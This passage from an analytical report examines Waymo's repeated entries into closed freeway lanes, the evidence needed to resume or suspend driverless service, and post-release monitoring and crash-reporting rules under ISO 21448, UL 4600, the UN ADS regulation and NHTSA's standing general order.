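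The 9 November entries into closed freeway lanes are harder to explain as a new variant. Cones had closed the lanes for construction, as on 18 May, and the June update was meant to handle that situation. Waymo has not published the cause. The cones may have stood further apart, or the software may have detected them but ranked another hazard higher. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is consistent with either explanation.

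Waymo's description of the problem broadened from entering "freeway construction zones" in its June recall to entering closed lanes in its November recall. The broader category is better to design for, because signs, cones and patrol cars can all mean that a road is closed. Software that handles each marker separately needs a new repair for every marker its developers overlooked. Software would be safer if it estimated whether a lane is open to traffic and treated several kinds of evidence as reasons for doubt, such as every other driver staying out of the lane. That rule would also cause mistakes, since a lane can be empty because traffic is light.

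### Limits that a car must enforce itself

Limits on an ODD differ in how much they require of the car:

| Limit | How the company enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No freeways | Removes them from the routes | Seldom, because freeways do not move |
| No planned construction zones | Matches a list of closures to the map | The list is late or incomplete, or the crew closes a different lane |
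| No flood-prone roads in heavy rain | Combines weather information with the map | Water rises somewhere unexpected |
| No closed lanes or flooded roads at all | Relies on the car's software to recognise them | The software misses the hazard, or detects it and drives on |

The limit in the last row does not by itself add protection, because a car that cannot recognise a closed lane also cannot recognise that it is about to leave its ODD. Writing "no closed lanes" into the system's description may clarify who is responsible, but it does not change how the car drives.

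Outside information can cover some of the cases that the car would miss. Suppose a list contains 90 per cent of all closures, and the software recognises 99 per cent of the closures it meets. If the two errors are independent, both the list and the software miss only one closure in 1,000. But the closures missing from the list are probably those that crews set up at short notice, and they may also be the worst marked. If the software recognises only 90 per cent of these, both miss one closure in 100.

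Koopman concludes from Waymo's record that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice". He doubts that a company can track every hazard in real time. The events support his view on construction zones, where Waymo's measures in April did not prevent the entries in May. They are not evidence against simple limits that need no tracking, such as a ban on all freeways. Such a ban is much more restrictive, however, because it also rules out thousands of miles of road with nothing wrong with them.

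A new limit must also reach cars already on the road. California now allows officials to order cars to leave an area within two minutes. These orders work even if the cars don't recognise the danger, but an official has to know about it first. A company whose cars disobey may have its permit suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

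### How much evidence a return needs

In June, Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it had started to install the update. Ordinary driving could hardly have shown in nine days that the repair worked. Between 11 April and 18 May, entries occurred on three days, or about one day every two weeks. By the same calculation as for test miles, the whole fleet would have to drive on the freeways for nearly six weeks without an entry to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Test cars with a specialist on board would need more than a year if they drove a tenth as much.

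Counting closures is more efficient than counting days. If the repaired software still entered one closure in 100, it would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in about 300 closures. These should differ in layout, lighting and markings, because 300 passes through the same closure would mostly test how the software handles that one. Engineers can send test cars to find closures, and can add recordings and simulations. When the specialist takes over before a cone line, the engineers must also work out what the software would have done next.

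Even a long run without entries into closed lanes can be misleading. If the November filing lists every entry since the return, Waymo's cars went 98 days without one, from 25 June to 30 September, and would have passed the six-week test by early August. They then entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days. At that rate, they would have made about 27 entries in the first 98 days, so chance is unlikely to explain the summer gap, even allowing for entries that came in groups. The amount of freeway driving, the kind of roadworks, the software or something else had probably changed. The sixth-generation cars may also have started to use freeways, since Waymo included them in the November recall.

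A company therefore needs a rule for when to suspend freeway driving again, as well as one for when to resume it. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes. In the autumn, it continued driverless freeway service through eight such entries in five weeks, and confirmed the national pause only after California had acted. Waymo could have prevented most of the later entries by adopting a rule in June to stop freeway driving after one confirmed entry until engineers had found the cause. That rule would also have kept its cars off freeways for weeks because of an event in which nobody was hurt.

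Koopman makes a similar complaint about April: he sees no sign that Waymo acted on the first entry before five more followed. He also objects that Waymo issued its recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones only after prominent news stories. That criticism fits the freeways better than the floods, because Waymo's flood filing lists a single event and a decision to recall within four days.

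### Isolated incidents or an imminent hazard

Potter reports that Waymo calls the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and describes the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology. The DMV calls Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment after the corrective measures that followed 18 May.

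The two descriptions use different measures. The entries may well be rare per mile, although Waymo has not published a rate. But a closed lane, unlike an ordinary freeway, may have a crew on foot who rely on the cones to keep traffic out. Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that entering is harmless. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11 entries.

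Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers also does not show whether its cars handle these situations better than people do, because it excludes freeways and cases where a car enters a flooded road or closed freeway without a collision.

The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Potter reports that the company must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This requirement is broader than the June repair and would cover a traffic break. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle or how low the failure rate must be, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the test is.

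*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists in the cars. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo's only remedy for closed lanes was still to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

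## Rules on watching vehicles after release

No developer can prove before release that an ADS has no unknown hazards, so standards and laws also cover what has to happen afterwards. Under ISO 21448's chapter on the operation phase, developers have to watch for incidents, for triggering conditions they had not identified and for changes in the vehicle's surroundings, such as new kinds of road user. If the risk is no longer acceptable, they have to reduce it, for example with a software update or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it sets no deadline for informing an authority.

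UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for driverless vehicles, first published in 2020, is more specific about what to measure. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Developers check its claims against *safety performance indicators*, each with a threshold. One claim might be that the cars wait for a school bus until its stop arm folds back, with a threshold of one failure in 100,000 encounters. If the cars fail more often, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has crashed.

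A broad indicator can reveal a hazard that no claim covers because nobody had thought of it. A developer could count how often an object's path differs sharply from the predicted one, or how often the software first detects an object when the car is already too close to stop. A pickup towed at an angle could show up in the first count before any engineer had thought about towing.

### Releasing vehicles before their safety is certain

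Koopman and Michael Wagner, in their 2020 paper on "positive trust balance", use such indicators to justify releasing vehicles before anyone can prove a low death rate. They ask for sound engineering, a feasible amount of testing, a strong safety culture, and a commitment to monitor the vehicles in service and act on the results. A company can then release vehicles with less confidence in their safety than traditional safety engineering demands, but it must monitor them more strictly.

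An invented example shows how much a commitment to stop can matter. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a fleet would cause 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and a 20 per cent chance that an undiscovered flaw would make it cause three times as many. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the safer fleet would save about 87 lives over 10 billion miles, and the flawed one would cause about 218 extra deaths. If the company keeps driving whatever happens, the expected saving is 26 lives. If it commits to stopping for good after two or more deaths in the first 100 million miles, it has an 84 per cent chance of stopping the flawed fleet and a 2 per cent chance of stopping the safer one, and the expected saving rises to 61 lives.

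The public bears the risk of this learning period, mostly without having agreed to it. Even with the stopping rule, the bad fleet would kill about two more people in its first 100 million miles than human drivers would have. Supporters of early release reply that human drivers go on killing people during any delay. In the example, never releasing the fleet would forgo the 61 lives that release is expected to save.

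The reply is strong if the fleet is probably safer than human drivers, but it leaves out the options between full release and no release. A company can keep well-supervised safety drivers in its cars, or start with a smaller ODD, and continue learning at less risk to others. The reply is also much weaker for a company that does not keep its commitment, since more than half of the expected saving comes from the stopping rule. Waymo confirmed a national pause in freeway service in November 2026 only after California's freeway restriction, which suggests that someone outside the company needs the power to enforce such a commitment.

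### The United Nations regulation

New United Nations rules will give many national authorities a formal role in monitoring. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle-security company. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties:

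| | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect | Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals of vehicles | Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the rules |
| Way out | A country can object or postpone | A country can give written notice that it cannot adopt the rules |

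CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the June vote was unanimous and that more than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part. But the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft in a treaty notice dated 30 July. The regulation is adopted, and takes effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, and the UN expects it to take effect in January 2027.

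The other version has no automatic effect on US companies. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the United States would first have to adopt the rules through its own process.

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests (session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This approach suits rare hazards because a fixed set of tests covers only hazards that somebody has listed.

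A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for safety over the vehicle's whole life. It must also submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must have a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

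The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer would explain how it applies this benchmark, and authorities would not presume that any one method is better than another. This allows for different technologies, but two companies could meet the benchmark with figures that nobody can compare.

How much an audit reveals will also depend on this guidance, which experts were still revising in mid-2026. One draft called for "effective communication channels" within the company and with outsiders. Under a proposed replacement, auditors would check only whether such channels exist. A similar change would shift the training check towards whether the company has training plans. Auditors can verify more easily that a channel exists than that it works, but an existing channel can still fail when it is needed.

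Under another proposal, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence after release, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the analysis would not necessarily lead to corrective action. This is reasonable, since many occurrences need no repair, but an authority would then have to examine decisions to do nothing as closely as it examines repairs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the draft guidance includes reporting templates and defines thresholds for them.

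The regulation applies its benchmark within the vehicle's ODD. When a system relies on a person to take over on request and that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to Autocrypt. In one annex, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with GlobalAutoRegs' wording, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate, because stopping usually reduces the risk but may not minimise it. The fallback starts only if the software detects that it cannot continue.

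### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers must have a safety management system and report specified data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approve vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal oversight depends more on what happens after release.

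The main US reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025. It applied to 106 named manufacturers and operators in May 2026. They must report a crash if the ADS or level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, even if only through an unverified allegation or a news report.

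| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
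| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its ODD. An outsider would need these items to work out whether a car had failed to recognise its limits. The reports also lack each fleet's mileage, so they cannot be used alone to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to collect mileage because the agency uses the reports as an early warning, not to compare companies.

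In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version does not meaningfully address under-reporting. NHTSA declined to require independent verification, which would delay the reports, but says it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for missing crashes. These checks are most likely to work for serious crashes and less likely to reveal that a driver-assistance system was engaged in a crash the police recorded as ordinary.

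### Near misses that companies need not report

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle also counts as involved if it contributes to a crash between others. The definition excludes incidents without an impact, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance, passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed freeway lane. The head of NHTSA nevertheless told companies in July 2026 to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

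NHTSA has other ways to learn of such events. A manufacturer must report a safety defect whether or not it has caused a crash, and the agency can demand records once it opens an investigation. Both depend on somebody first recognising the problem. In the school bus case, NHTSA began its inquiry after a media report about a single car in Atlanta.

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies. This objection is sound for near misses in general. The agency expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year and estimates that each takes two hours. If companies also had to report 100 near misses for every crash, those reports would take more than a million hours a year at the same rate.

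The objection about reporting time is weak if companies only have to report a short list of serious violations. Schools in Austin and Atlanta had counted 33 illegal passes by Waymo cars by early 2026, and Waymo later listed 24 entries into freeway closures. Reporting all 57 would have taken about 114 hours over 18 months. Companies already spend an estimated 19,208 hours a year complying with the order.

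Some states require additional reports, which could fill part of the gap, but NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace the differing state rules. On 31 July 2026, it asked for comments by 31 July 2027 on planned guidance for automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance, work zones and data monitoring. The guidance would not by itself require companies to report anything.

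Even a much broader reporting duty would miss events that neither the car nor the company noticed, although outside cameras like those on Austin's school buses can record some of them. With level 2 systems, if the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash to report, although the carmaker may have a recording of the takeover.

### Must companies warn their competitors?

The US order requires companies to inform NHTSA but not one another, and under the EU rules, reports go to the approval authorities. The proposed UN guidance mentions external channels for "information sharing" but does not require companies to warn competitors about a particular hazard. In the United States, competitors mostly have to rely on what NHTSA publishes.

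Recall reports are the most useful of these publications because they explain what went wrong, but they come late. Waymo filed its school bus recall 79 days after the first event in the report's chronology. Crash reports come sooner, but companies can keep parts of them confidential or leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did after its vehicle dragged a pedestrian.

Airlines share more safety information, although much of this is voluntary. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report unsafe situations to a NASA system, and airlines pool flight data through a Federal Aviation Administration programme. Some protection against penalties encourages people to report their own mistakes. A similar arrangement for robotaxis would need limits, because a company should not escape responsibility for a known hazard by reporting it and then continuing as before.

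If companies shared what they learn about rare hazards, fewer of them would have to discover the same hazard through a dangerous event of their own. Suppose five companies each drive a million miles a day, and a hazard occurs once in 100 million miles. Each company would meet the hazard after 100 days on average, but the first of the five would meet it after 20 days on average. If that company warns the others in time, the other four can prepare before it happens to them.

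A company can give competitors a useful warning without revealing how its software works. For example, "A pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned stays at an angle" would be enough for one of them to build a simulation. A recording of the scene would help more, but the company would have to protect the privacy of the people in it.

Publishing a hazard may also raise the legal standard for other companies. According to Autocrypt, the UN rules require vehicles to prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A company could hardly argue that a hazard was unforeseeable after a competitor had publicly described it.
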